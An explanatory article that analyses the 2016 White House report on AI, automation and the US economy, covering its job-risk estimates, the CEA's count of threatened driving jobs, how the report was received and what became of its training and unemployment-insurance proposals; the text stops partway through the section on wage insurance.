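# The 2016 White House report "Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy"

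## Why the White House wrote the report, and its economic argument

*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), by the Executive Office of the President, is a US government report on what artificial intelligence (AI) would do to American jobs, wages and economic growth, and on how the government should respond. The White House released it on December 20, 2016, a month before President Barack Obama left office. Staff from five White House offices wrote it. Five officials signed the covering letter:

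- Jason Furman, chair of the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), the small office that gives the president economic analysis
- John Holdren, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy
- Cecilia Muñoz, director of the Domestic Policy Council
- Megan Smith, the US Chief Technology Officer
- Jeffrey Zients, director of the National Economic Council

Staff from the Office of Management and Budget contributed to the report, but the office did not sign it. The officials who signed it argued that AI would make the country richer, that the gains would not spread on their own, and that policy would greatly affect who received them.

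### Origins

The report grew out of an AI initiative that the White House announced in May 2016. The White House then planned to hold four public workshops, as Darrow (2016) reported in *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence*. The initiative considered jobs from the start. Ed Felten, the deputy chief technology officer, wrote that AI would "create new jobs while phasing out some old ones," a passage R&D World quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Goes to Washington*.

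The four workshops became five, starting in Seattle in late May, and more than 2,000 people attended in person. The last, held in New York on July 7, covered social and economic effects. The Office of Science and Technology Policy also issued a request for information, an open call for written comments, and received 161 responses.

The first product was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published in October by the body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies. It dealt mostly with regulation, research, fairness and safety. It covered the economy in a single page, which left the economic questions to a separate White House working group. Its Recommendation 15 called for a follow-on report on AI and the job market by the end of the year, and that report came out eleven days before the deadline. Donald Trump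 had won the presidential election between the two reports, so the staff were now writing advice for a successor from the other party.

### What AI meant in 2016

The October report acknowledged that practitioners had no agreed definition of AI. It distinguished narrow AI, which handles a specific job such as translation or driving, from general AI, which would match people across the full range of mental tasks. Nearly all the economic argument concerns narrow AI, because the signers thought general AI was unlikely within 20 years.

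The report's main example of progress was the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in which programs identify what a photograph shows. The best program got 26 percent of images wrong in 2011 and 3.5 percent wrong in 2015, while people got about 5 percent wrong by the same measure. Programmers used machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from a large set of examples instead of following rules written by people, and they benefited from bigger data sets and faster computers.

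Many jobs include tasks that depend on seeing, and a machine that can see might do those tasks. The Executive Office of the President therefore treated AI as a collection of technologies, each suited to particular tasks, and expected its effects to vary across occupations. In 2016, the office thought people still had the advantage in creativity, judgment, social intelligence and work with the hands.

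### Why more AI was welcome

The economic argument starts from a slowdown in productivity growth that had little to do with AI. Labor productivity, meaning output per hour worked, grew by 2.5 percent a year in the United States in the decade after 1995, but by 1.0 percent a year in the decade after 2005. Output per hour doubles in about 28 years at the faster rate and about 70 at the slower one. Productivity growth had slowed in 30 of 31 advanced economies, and the staff linked the slowdown to weaker growth in real wages.

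Labor productivity can rise because workers have more equipment, or because a country gets more output from the same labor and equipment. Economists call the second source total factor productivity. Both sources had weakened. The White House staff blamed much of the slowdown on low investment, but they also thought the fall in total factor productivity growth was important, and they hoped AI would help reverse it. They quoted Furman's remark from a July 2016 speech that his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough [of it]." GeekWire, a technology news site, reported that Furman repeated the point to reporters on the day of the report's release.

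In 2016 there could be only thin evidence that AI would raise productivity growth. The best was a 2015 study of industrial robots in 17 countries by the economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who estimated that robots had added 0.36 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth between 1993 and 2007. But those were factory machines, mostly installed before the advances in learning software that prompted the report. The staff also cited a projection from the consulting firm Accenture, which no one could yet check, that AI could double annual growth rates in 12 developed economies by 2035. They conceded that AI had not yet had a large effect on productivity growth.

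Skeptics also pointed to the slowdown, arguing that output per hour would have been rising quickly if machines were replacing workers quickly. CEPR (2016), the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, made this point five days before the report came out. The economist Dean Baker repeated it after Obama warned about automation in his farewell address. Baker (2017), in *Badly Confused Economics*, called it bizarre to worry about mass displacement while productivity was growing by less than 1 percent a year.

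This objection is strong against claims about the present but weaker against the report, which mostly made a forecast. It does apply to one sentence, where the staff wrote that AI had "in some cases" already acted as a shock to local labor markets but gave no example.

### Who gains and who loses

Higher productivity usually raises average wages, but many people can still end up worse off. The staff used two periods of history to show that different groups can lose out at different times.

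In the 19th century, mass production with interchangeable parts let less skilled workers make goods that skilled artisans had made from start to finish. Output per hour rose, which allowed living standards to rise too, but the artisans' skills lost much of their value. Some English weavers had smashed looms in the Luddite riots because they feared such a loss, and White House staff noted that their fears came true.

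Computers had the opposite effect. They took over predictable tasks that programmers could easily write down as rules, which hurt filing clerks, switchboard operators and assembly line workers. They also made people who solve problems or work with abstractions more productive. Economists call this skill-biased technical change, meaning change that raises demand for more skilled workers relative to less skilled ones. The report's main figure for its size comes from the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They attributed about 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand toward college graduates between 1970 and 1998 to workers doing less routine manual work and more non-routine mental work.

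The White House staff expected AI to affect workers over the following decade as computers had. The studies they relied on gave estimates ranging from 9 to 47 percent of US jobs at risk, and found that low-paid and less educated workers were the most exposed.

Researchers disagreed about how much of the rise in inequality this account explains. *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, a 2017 paper from the Economic Policy Institute, another left-leaning think tank, compared the timing of automation with that of changes in wages and inequality. Signs of automation such as productivity growth and investment in software rose fast in the late 1990s, when wages grew for workers at all pay levels. They were weak from 1973 to 1995 and again after 2002, when most people's pay stagnated and inequality widened. The institute also pointed out that wage gaps are overwhelmingly between workers in the same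 occupation, whereas the story about clerks and analysts concerns gaps between occupations.

That counts against the view that technology is the main cause. The White House report is more careful and lists technology alongside slower gains in education, weaker unions and a lower minimum wage. But its prediction that AI would hold down pay for the lowest earners depends on the skill-bias pattern continuing, which Baker doubted. In Baker's example, better diagnostic equipment could let a skilled technician assess a patient as well as the best doctor.

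Workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed or a company moved took large pay cuts and recovered slowly. Research by Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, which the staff cited, found that ten or more years later these workers still earned at least 10 percent less than before. The staff also drew on work by Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson showing that local economic shocks can depress employment and wages for a long time. Davis and von Wachter studied job loss in general, and Autor, Dorn and Hanson studied competition from Chinese imports, so neither study is about AI. They show that American workers recovered badly from sudden job loss whatever the cause. That is good reason to worry about automation if it arrives suddenly and hits particular places, but neither study shows whether it will.

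### "Technology is not destiny"

The staff made two separate arguments under this heading. The first is that prices and the supply of workers influence which technologies get built, because inventions come from firms looking for profit. Economists call this directed technical change, and the report cites the economist Daron Acemoglu for it.

Suppose a company could build either a product that makes college graduates more productive or one that lets people without degrees do work that graduates do now. The first has many potential users if graduates are plentiful, while the second saves its buyers more money if graduates are expensive.

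The staff found historical examples of both incentives. Skilled artisans were scarce and costly in the 1800s, so it was profitable to invent machines that cheaper workers could run. By the 1990s the supply of educated workers had grown, which made it profitable to invent tools for them to use. But graduates' pay advantage had also risen, which strengthened the incentive to invent technology that let less skilled workers replace them. Tax software, for instance, already let less skilled preparers replace certified accountants in some situations.

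The theory gives reasons why AI might favor more-skilled workers and reasons why it might favor less-skilled ones, but the staff offered no measurement of which were stronger. They concluded only that AI's path "may shift and change" with economic incentives. That is enough to reject the idea that AI has one fixed effect on wages, but it is hard to reconcile with the forecast of continued skill bias a few pages earlier.

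The second argument is based on a comparison with other rich countries. The staff wrote that these countries had gone through technological change similar to America's over four decades, yet income inequality had risen further in the United States. The bottom 90 percent of American households received two-thirds of all income in the late 1970s and about half by the time of the report. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work had also fallen more steeply than almost anywhere else. Because similar technology could not explain such different results, the staff pointed to institutions and policies where the United States lagged, such as collective bargaining, minimum wages and spending on programs that help people into work.

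The inference is weaker than it looks, because the report charts inequality and men's participation in the labor force but not how far each country had adopted computers or robots. Countries with access to the same technology may use it differently. The theory of directed technical change weakens the inference further, since it implies that firms facing different wages and supplies of skill will choose different machines, so technology can't be treated as constant across countries.

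Countries also differ in their industries, their exposure to trade and the age of their populations, any of which might affect inequality. Even if policy explains the gap, comparing whole countries cannot show which policy caused it. Studying a reform that reached some regions of one country before others would be a much better test.

The staff seem to have partly recognized the problem. In the passage with the charts, they wrote that if technology cannot explain the differences, that "suggests" policy may matter. Seventeen pages earlier, they had stated without that caution that the advanced economies had different outcomes "because they have had different institutions and policies." The evidence supports the cautious version. It still counts against the view that technology alone determines how a country's workers fare, and the staff needed that point most for the recommendations that followed.

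### Box 2: "The End of Work?"

The argument so far assumes that AI will behave like earlier technologies. In a two-page box, the staff explain why it might not. Earlier machines replaced muscle or sped up calculation, and people moved to work that needed intelligence. AI might copy intelligence itself, which would raise the question of whether it helps many workers at all, rather than which ones it helps.

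The box contains two scenarios. The milder one comes from Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who call it superstar-biased technological change and popularized it in their 2014 book *The Second Machine Age*. People would still work, but most of the new income would go to the owners of the winning products, a group far smaller than the highly skilled, because a few winners tend to take most of an information technology market. The staff set this beside a chart showing that the share of US income going to the top 0.01 percent had been rising.

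In the more extreme scenario, production requires hardly any workers. Most households live on wages, so society would have to find another way to distribute what it produces. The staff called this speculative and said they had included it to encourage discussion. At the end of the box, they acknowledged that AI might instead create new products and jobs, as earlier technologies had. In the executive summary, they described higher wages and more leisure for a wide range of workers as the "most plausible outcome".

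### How people received it

Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors rapid adoption of new technology, responded the same day in a press release by New, *The White House Gets It Half Right on Artificial Intelligence*. Castro praised the report's support for research, education and retraining, but objected that it gave "undue credence" to people who expect AI to worsen inequality. Castro also said the report was wrong to suggest that a productivity explosion would destroy jobs faster than the economy could cope.

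The second complaint is inaccurate. The staff complained of too little productivity growth, discussed the end of work only in a box they labeled speculative, and expected broad gains. In the policy chapter, they did ask officials to prepare for a larger shock, but as the extreme case in a range that began with no large new effect. Castro was more accurate about inequality, since the staff did predict that automation would increase it. The statement offered no evidence that automation would not increase inequality.

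The political blog emptywheel made the opposite complaint from the left. *The Future of Work Part 2* (2016) accused the staff of blaming displaced workers for their own low pay and of burying the bad news in Box 2. The first charge has some merit. The staff attributed lasting pay losses to workers' declining ability to match their skills to new jobs or retrain for them, and didn't consider in that passage whether the new jobs were simply worse. But two sentences later they described automation as a shock to whole local economies and called for a safety net, which hardly blames the workers. As for the second charge, the executive summary includes the superstar scenario, on the report's second page, but omits the possibility that the economy might stop needing most workers.

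The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI, Automation and the U.S. Economy* (2017) was friendlier, and took the report as a sign that AI now called for serious strategies from business and government. The most common doubt was about timing. *The long term jobs killer is not China* (2016), a newspaper article published the day after the report, noted that few of the proposed policies were ones Trump had said he would pursue. Feldman (2017), in *White House Frames AI Policy*, expected most of the recommendations to "fall by the wayside."

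## How the report estimated the number of threatened jobs

The report estimated that 9 to 47 percent of US jobs could be threatened over the next decade or two. The low figure came from a study by three economists in Germany and the high figure from a study by two researchers at Oxford. Both studies counted a job as threatened if the researchers judged that machines could take over its tasks, and neither forecast how many people would lose their jobs. The two groups disagreed more about what to count than about what AI could do.

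### 47 percent: counting occupations

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people do in each occupation. With a group of machine learning researchers, they picked 70 occupations they felt sure about and gave each a 1 if they believed that state-of-the-art equipment, with enough data, could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. Cashiers, taxi drivers and paralegals got a 1, while lawyers, chief executives and waiters got a 0.

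A statistical model extended these judgments to all 702 occupations in the study. Frey and Osborne thought machines would struggle with handling objects in cluttered places, with creative work and with social skills. They chose nine O\*NET ratings to stand for these difficulties, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model fitted a pattern linking the nine ratings to the labels on the 70 occupations, then used that pattern to give every occupation a score, *f*. A standard formula turns the score into a probability:

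P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of zero gives a probability of 50 percent, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70 percent. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability of automation was above 70 percent, and counted everyone who worked in such occupations in 2010. These workers held roughly 65 million of the 138 million jobs covered, or 47 percent.

The 47 percent figure is the share of jobs in occupations that scored above 70 percent, not an average probability. Jobs in an occupation that scored 71 percent count the same as jobs in one that scored 99, while jobs in one that scored 69 are left out. Light truck drivers and housekeepers both scored 69 percent and janitors scored 66, so a slightly lower cutoff would have added all of them.

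Frey and Osborne tested the model by fitting it to half of the labeled occupations and using it to predict the labels of the other half. They repeated this 100 times. The model scored nearly 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is a good result, but it measures agreement with the researchers' own opinions, which nobody could check because most of the technology was not yet in use.

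The model's estimate could also contradict a label, since Frey and Osborne assumed that some labels were mistaken. Some results are odd. The researchers had labeled waiters as safe, but the model gave them a 94 percent chance of being automated. It gave barbers 80 percent and hairdressers 11 percent. Travel agents got 10 percent, although the White House staff listed them among the workers most vulnerable to computers.

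Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," and they left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. Their time frame was "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two." White House staff gave it as a decade or two, omitting "unspecified." In a set of slides, the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) called the measure "subjective, forward-looking," but the December report did not include this warning.

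### 9 percent: counting workers

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected that a rating for a whole occupation misses the fact that people with the same job title often do quite different work. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, commissioned their working paper, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. They used an international survey in which individual workers report their tasks.

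The survey places each American worker only in a broad occupational group, so several of Frey and Osborne's probabilities might fit the same person. Arntz and colleagues dealt with this in steps:

1. They gave each worker all the probabilities that might apply, with equal weight.
2. They estimated how those probabilities varied with the worker's tasks, and with other traits such as education and income.
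3. They used that relationship to predict one probability for each worker.
4. They gave more weight to whichever of the worker's possible probabilities lay closest to the prediction, and repeated the estimate until the weights settled.

They then counted the workers whose predicted probability of automation was at least 70 percent, the same cutoff as before. In the United States, 9 percent of workers met that cutoff.

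Arntz and colleagues attribute the difference to tasks that are hard to automate, especially dealing with other people. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, but only 24 percent of these clerks do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had a 92 percent probability, and only 4 percent of them do their jobs without either.

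An invented example shows how the method of counting can produce such a gap. A town has 100 workers, of whom 50 are insurance clerks and 50 are nurses. New software can process claim forms but cannot calm an angry customer. The standard description of a clerk's job is mostly about forms, so a panel that judges whole occupations marks clerks as automatable, and half the town's jobs count as threatened. Then someone asks each clerk what they actually do. Ten only process forms, while the other 40 also phone claimants and settle disputes. Based on these answers, only 10 of the 100 jobs count as threatened.

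Neither count shows how many clerks will keep their jobs. If forms take up half the day for those 40 clerks and software takes over the forms, 20 people could do the remaining work. The firm might then dismiss the other 20, even though none of their jobs is fully automatable. Or cheaper claims handling might attract enough customers to keep all 40 busy.

Counting by worker is still the better approach, because employers automate tasks and workers' tasks vary. But 9 percent may not be a safe lower limit. Arntz and colleagues built it from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so if the Oxford labels behind those probabilities were wrong, both numbers are wrong. Arntz and colleagues also used a regression, and its predictions usually vary less than the data behind them, so fewer workers would pass a 70 percent cutoff even if tasks mattered little. This may explain some of the drop from 47 to 9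 percent.

The report described the 9 percent as jobs at risk of being "completely displaced," which is too strong for a predicted probability of 70 percent or more. Both numbers come from one set of expert guesses, counted in two ways, and the true share could lie outside them. The report presented them as the ends of a range, which makes them look like a margin of error.

### Which workers were most exposed

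The CEA grouped Frey and Osborne's occupations by pay and reported figures of 83 percent for jobs paying less than $20 an hour, 31 percent for those paying $20 to $40, and 4 percent for those paying more than $40. The report is unclear about what these percentages measure. The chart's title describes them as the "share of jobs with high probability of automation," and the text also refers to 83 percent of jobs, but the chart's axis is labeled "median probability of automation."

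The median probability of automation is different from the share of jobs above Frey and Osborne's cutoff. For example, if three equally large occupations have probabilities of 20, 83 and 95 percent, the median is 83 percent, but two-thirds of the jobs are above the cutoff.

The axis label is almost certainly the correct one. The CEA had published the same numbers in February 2016 in its annual Economic Report of the President. That report's overview refers to a "likelihood of being automated," as quoted by the Oxford Martin School (2016), where Frey and Osborne worked. *U.S. sees robots taking well-paying jobs*, an article in the trade magazine CIO, gave the 31 percent as a median probability. Furman (2016) showed the same three bars under the title "Probability of Automation" in *Is This Time Different?*, a talk he gave eight days before the December report came out.

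The mistake doesn't overturn the finding, because a median of 83 percent means that at least half of the low-wage group is above the 70 percent cutoff. But the sentence in the report overstates what the calculation supports. In February, *White House: Robots are coming for low-wage workers' jobs* (2016), in the Washington Examiner, had gone further, telling readers there was an 83 percent chance that low-wage workers would lose their jobs to robots, although Frey and Osborne had estimated only whether machines could do the work.

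The breakdown by education comes from Arntz and colleagues, and it really is a share of jobs:

| Education of US workers | Share in highly automatable jobs |
|---|---|
| Less than high school | 44% |
| High school | 19% |
| Trade school certificate | 8% |
| Associate's degree | 6% |
| Bachelor's degree | 1% |
| Graduate degree | 0% |

Arntz and colleagues also used education as one of the traits to predict the probability that each worker's job would be automated. Two people who report identical tasks can therefore get different probabilities because one has a degree, so the model may account for some of the difference in risk between education levels.

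White House staff wrote that research "consistently finds" that the threat is concentrated among lower-paid and less educated workers. The two studies agree on this, but they share the same labels, so their findings are largely not independent. The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that machines would stay weak at creative and social work, which well-paid graduates do more of.

The staff expected skill-biased technical change to continue, but Frey and Osborne saw more of a break with the past. They thought computers had mostly removed middle-wage jobs and that the next wave of automation would mainly affect low-wage ones.

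### The estimate for drivers

The CEA made one job estimate of its own, concluding that automated vehicles, meaning vehicles that need no human driver, might threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million existing jobs. For each of six groups of workers who mainly drive, it multiplied the number of jobs by a "replacement weight," its estimate of the share that automated vehicles would threaten. For heavy truck drivers, multiplying 1,678,280 jobs by the low-end weight of 0.8 gives about 1.34 million threatened jobs.

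| Drivers | Jobs, May 2015 (thousands) | CEA weight | Threatened jobs (thousands) | Frey and Osborne probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck | 1,678 | 0.8–1.0 | 1,343–1,678 | 79% |
| Light truck and delivery | 827 | 0.2–0.6 | 165–496 | 69% |
| School and special-client bus | 506 | 0.3–0.4 | 152–202 | 89% |
| Self-employed, ride-sharing | 364 | 0.9–1.0 | 328–364 | none |
| Taxi and chauffeur | 181 | 0.6–1.0 | 109–181 | 89% |
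| Transit and intercity bus | 169 | 0.6–1.0 | 101–169 | 67% |
| Total | 3,724 | | 2,197–3,090 | |

Drivers of heavy trucks account for 61 percent of the low total and 54 percent of the high one, so the estimate's accuracy depends largely on the weight assigned to them. If their low weight were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the low total would fall to about 1.5 million.

It is hard to judge which weight is better because the CEA did not show how it got any particular number from the detailed job descriptions, case studies, and surveys of existing and planned technologies it said it had used. It did explain that school bus drivers got a low weight because they also look after children, while intercity bus drivers do little besides drive. Arntz and colleagues made the same objection to counting whole occupations. It explains the widest disagreement in the table, which is over school bus drivers. Frey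 and Osborne put them at 89 percent, while the CEA expected automated vehicles to threaten only 30 to 40 percent of their jobs.

To estimate the number of ride-sharing drivers, the CEA assumed that Uber's count of active drivers had kept doubling every six months into 2015, which gave about 324,000 people. Lyft drivers made up most of the rest of the total. Many drivers worked part-time, so the total includes both full-time jobs and occasional work.

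The CEA cautioned that the total is a gross count, which does not subtract new jobs from the threatened ones, and that the changes "may take years or decades to occur." Because the estimate has no date, it is hard to disprove. The phrase "threatened or substantially altered" covers both a trucker who loses all work and a delivery driver who stops driving but still carries parcels to the door.

The count excludes people who drive for only part of their work. The CEA expected them to gain, since a salesperson, for example, could work while the car drove itself. It worried most about truck and delivery drivers, some of whom earned more than other workers with the same education. If they lost those jobs, they might need retraining to find equally good pay.

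### The comparison with ordinary job loss

To put the estimates that 9 to 47 percent of jobs were threatened in context, White House staff noted that shrinking and closing businesses destroy about 6 percent of US jobs every three months, while other businesses add slightly more. They wrote that the economy had "repeatedly proven itself capable of handling this scale of change."

If 47 percent of jobs, the high estimate, disappeared evenly over 20 years, the quarterly loss would be about 0.6 percent. Over 10 years, it would be about 1.2 percent. These losses would raise ordinary job destruction by only a tenth to a fifth.

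But ordinary job losses differ from losses to automation. At 6 percent a quarter, ordinary losses add up to 240 percent of all jobs in ten years, which is possible only because businesses keep creating jobs to replace those they destroy. Cooks whose restaurant closes can usually look for work at another restaurant, whereas if machines take over an occupation, other employers stop hiring for it too.

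If the 1.34 million heavy truck jobs in the CEA's low estimate disappeared over ten years, the loss would average about 34,000 jobs a quarter. Businesses destroy more than 8 million jobs in a normal quarter, so the loss would barely show in national statistics. Yet four out of five heavy truck jobs would be gone, and an experienced driver would have few places left to use a commercial license.

The effect on employment also depends on how quickly jobs disappear. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Technology and Innovation* (2016), a chapter of the February report, describes a hypothetical invention that makes half of all jobs obsolete within a year. Full employment might then take decades to return, as workers slowly retrain or retire. If the same losses came over many decades, mass unemployment would be much less likely. The December report briefly concedes that the outcome depends on how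 fast the changes come and how concentrated they are in occupations that are hard to leave. Both conditions determine whether the comparison is reassuring, and the staff had no estimate of either.

Some critics thought the whole exercise was alarmist. Atkinson (2018), the president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a pro-technology think tank, told a California state commission that Oxford researchers had made "vastly exaggerated" claims that AI and robotics would destroy 47 percent of US jobs in 20 years. Frey and Osborne had made no such forecast, though the criticism fairly applies to how people used their number. The foundation itself estimated that at most about 8 percent of jobs were at high risk by 2024. That is close to the OECD paper's figure but covers a much shorter period, so the similarity does not support either estimate.

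Atkinson had a better argument from history. The foundation had measured how fast occupations grew and shrank relative to the whole workforce since 1850, and found that the rate was at its lowest in that period. This measure is more relevant than the White House's 6 percent because it tracks occupations rather than employers. It is strong evidence that no wave of automation was under way in the years before 2016, but it can't rule out a later one. It also weakens the White House's reassurance, because if occupations had been unusually stable, American workers had little recent practice at moving between them.

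### Four kinds of new work

All these numbers cover only jobs that already existed. The CEA also described four areas where it expected AI to create work directly. It called the first "engagement," meaning work done with the help of AI. Its examples were a health professional who explains a diagnosis that software helped to make, and a delivery worker who rides in an automated vehicle and carries packages the last 100 feet.

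"Development" covered the software engineers who build AI and the people who collect and manage data for it. The CEA thought it might also include philosophers and social scientists, who would advise on ethics and on how AI affects particular groups. "Supervision" covered monitoring, licensing and repairing AI systems, and included mechanics for automated vehicles and moderators for sensitive online discussions. "Response to paradigm shifts" covered jobs that arise when society reorganizes around AI, such as redesigning streets for driverless cars.

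The CEA gave no number for any of the four job categories, calling job growth "extremely difficult" to predict. That is reasonable, but it left readers with an estimate of millions of threatened jobs and only examples of jobs that might grow. Some of those examples describe what might remain of an old job rather than a new one, such as carrying packages the last 100 feet, which delivery drivers already do.

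The CEA also expected AI to create jobs indirectly, as higher incomes led people to spend more at places such as restaurants and shops. But Frey and Osborne had estimated the probability of automation at 92 percent for retail salespeople, 94 percent for waiters and 96 percent for restaurant cooks. If those estimates were right, much of the extra spending would go to businesses that could meet the demand with machines.

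## What the report recommended, and what became of it

"Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy" recommended three strategies: invest in AI, educate and train people for future jobs, and help workers through the transition while increasing their bargaining power over pay. The staff of the Executive Office of the President could not predict how fast AI would change the job market, so they recommended policies they thought worthwhile however fast the change came. Many of these were proposals Obama had already made.

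Trump took office a month after the report came out, and in March 2017 his Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, told the news site Axios that AI would not take over jobs for another 50 to 100 years. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, reports that AI's effect on workers was barely on the policy agenda until 2026 and that the federal government is still mostly at an impasse.

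### Investing in AI

The staff saw "a strong case" for more federal research money. They were more specific about cyberdefense, where they hoped AI would take over expensive expert work. As evidence, they cited an August 2016 government contest in which automated systems competed to find and patch software flaws.

The White House staff also raised two concerns about how companies would use AI. A large company with most of a market's customer data might improve its products so much that no newcomer could compete. And hiring software that learns from a company's current employees might reject good applicants who don't resemble them. The staff suggested exploring new legal protections against biased software, but thought it was probably too early to judge what AI meant for competition policy.

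The next administration accepted the report's recommendations on research most readily, and in February 2019 Trump ordered federal agencies to prioritize AI research. The report's concerns about market concentration and automated decisions got less federal attention. Brookings reports that a handful of companies now dominate AI development, and that states have taken the lead on automated decisions. California passed a law in 2024 requiring human judgment in some sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer will pay for care, and a politically mixed group of states has followed.

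### Education and training

The report used history to argue for more schooling. The average American born in 1951 had 6.2 more years of schooling than one born in 1876, and economists credited education with 14 percent of the growth in labor productivity over that period. It recommended more preschool places, computer science classes for all children, and two free years of community college, which it estimated could benefit 9 million more students.

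Congress never passed the community college plan, and in 2021 it dropped a similar one from President Joe Biden. Furman (2024), in *Policies for the future of work should be based on its past*, was still calling for universal preschool and more years of college. Even if passed, such policies take years to have their full effect, since a four-year-old who started preschool in 2017 would finish high school around 2031.

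For adults, the main proposal was more money for training. The United States spent 0.1 percent of GDP on active labor market policies, meaning public programs that help people into work, while other OECD countries spent 0.6 percent on average. The staff proposed a sixfold increase in funding under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal training law, from $3 billion to $18 billion a year. They assumed that each extra person would cost $6,000:

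($18 billion − $3 billion) ÷ $6,000 = 2.5 million more people trained each year

That is about as many people as the CEA's entire estimate of threatened driving jobs.

The staff said this would match Germany's spending as a share of GDP, but that seems inconsistent with their other figures. US GDP was about $18 trillion, so $18 billion was 0.1 percent of GDP, and the staff's chart shows Germany spending more on active labor market policies than most OECD countries. They may have meant a narrower category, such as training alone, but they didn't define it.

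The $6,000 is also uncertain. The existing program trained about 175,000 people a year on its $3 billion, or roughly $17,000 each, though that money also paid for other services such as job-search help. The training alone cost much less, according to Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* About 200,000 people a year receive training vouchers that cost $500 million in total, or about $2,500 each. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for people who lost jobs to foreign competition, spent $441 million on 21,286 people in 2021, or about $20,700 each, according to Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*.

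| Basis for the cost | Cost per person | Extra people $15 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Voucher alone | $2,500 | 6 million |
| White House assumption | $6,000 | 2.5 million |
| Whole training-law budget per person trained | $17,100 | 875,000 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance, 2021 | $20,700 | 724,000 |

The last figure is high partly because the program extended unemployment benefits for people in training. So $6,000 is a reasonable price for a course, but probably far too little if the government also supports the laid-off worker taking it.

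The increase never came. In 2024 Furman still put US spending at 0.1 percent of GDP, about a twentieth of Denmark's share.

More of the same training probably wouldn't have protected people from automation either. Jacobs and Canedy studied records, starting in 2017, of about 23 million completed periods of participation in the federal programs. Only about 5 percent of participants received any retraining. Afterward, 45 percent of people returned to the same industry and 27 percent to the same occupation.

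The two researchers also scored outcomes from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no change. Half of the score was based on the change in pay, and half on whether the new occupation involved less routine work. The median score was 0.01. The researchers attribute most of the good results to higher pay, which may partly reflect people's recovery from an unusually bad period.

This evidence has large gaps. The researchers had no control group, and only about 1 percent of the records in the one-tenth sample they summarize had enough data to score. They also left out people who were still unemployed after the program, which makes the results look better than they were. And routine work is a measure of exposure to older computers, so someone who moves from filing to writing reports counts as a success but may now be more exposed to AI.

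Randomized trials avoid the first problem, and Jacobs and Canedy report that past trials of public training found no statistically significant gains in employment or earnings. Furman calls the record mixed and wants the government to expand the programs that work well and close those that don't. The 2016 staff also wanted to direct money to programs with good results, but in their calculations they counted everyone trained, whether or not the training helped them.

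Apprenticeships look like the best candidate for expansion. They had the highest success rate in the 2026 study, although the people who enter them may already be more employable than most. The White House report cited research that apprentices earn up to $300,000 more than their peers over a lifetime.

### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's pay for a limited time after a layoff. States run it within federal rules, and some had cut how long benefits last. The report recommended that every state return to 26 weeks of benefits, with up to 52 more in states with high unemployment or rapid job loss. At the time, fewer than one in three unemployed people received benefits, and fewer than 20 states had enough reserves to cover a year of recession.

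The staff wrote that the system might need a much larger upgrade if job losses approached Frey and Osborne's 47 percent. They also favored work-sharing, in which an employer cuts everyone's hours instead of laying some people off, and the state pays partial benefits for the lost hours.

Congress did expand unemployment insurance in 2020 because of the pandemic, temporarily covering gig workers and other self-employed people. *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, from Equitable Growth, a think tank that studies inequality, reports that the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose as high as 88 percent. But the share was 90 percent in California and 25 percent in Florida, where benefits ran out sooner. This gap is good evidence for the staff's proposal of a national minimum, since the federal expansion was the same in both states.

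Since the expansion ended, self-employed people, most new graduates and many part-time workers have again usually received no benefits. About 16.5 million people were self-employed in 2025. When an employer uses AI instead of hiring a graduate, no one is laid off, so the insurance has nothing to cover. Equitable Growth proposes a modest weekly allowance for job seekers who don't qualify for the insurance. The 2016 plan for longer benefits would not have helped them.

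Otherwise the proposals of 2026 closely resemble those of 2016. *AI disruption plan*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, calls for a national minimum benefit and for payments that last longer when layoffs spike. *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*, from the workers' rights group NELP, notes that bipartisan commissions have recommended basic improvements since 1980.

### Wage insurance

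Unemployment benefits stop when a person takes a job, even if it pays much less than the old one. Obama proposed wage insurance, which would pay displaced workers who took a lower-paid job up to half of the wages they had lost.

Suppose a worker who earned $50,000 a year is laid off and finds a job that pays $40,000. For two years, wage insurance pays half the $10,000 difference, which brings the worker's income to $45,000 a year.

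The United States already had a small version of the proposed wage insurance when the report came out. From 2009, workers covered by Trade Adjustment Assistance could receive up to $10,000 over two years if they were at least 50 when they found a new job and it paid no more than $50,000.

The age limit let Hyman and colleagues measure the effect. They followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms and compared people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost them just before. The two groups should be nearly alike apart from their access to wage insurance. But other rules also change at 50. Disability benefits, for example, become easier to get. They therefore measured the difference at age 50 among workers whose firms had applied to the trade program and been refused, and subtracted it from their estimate.

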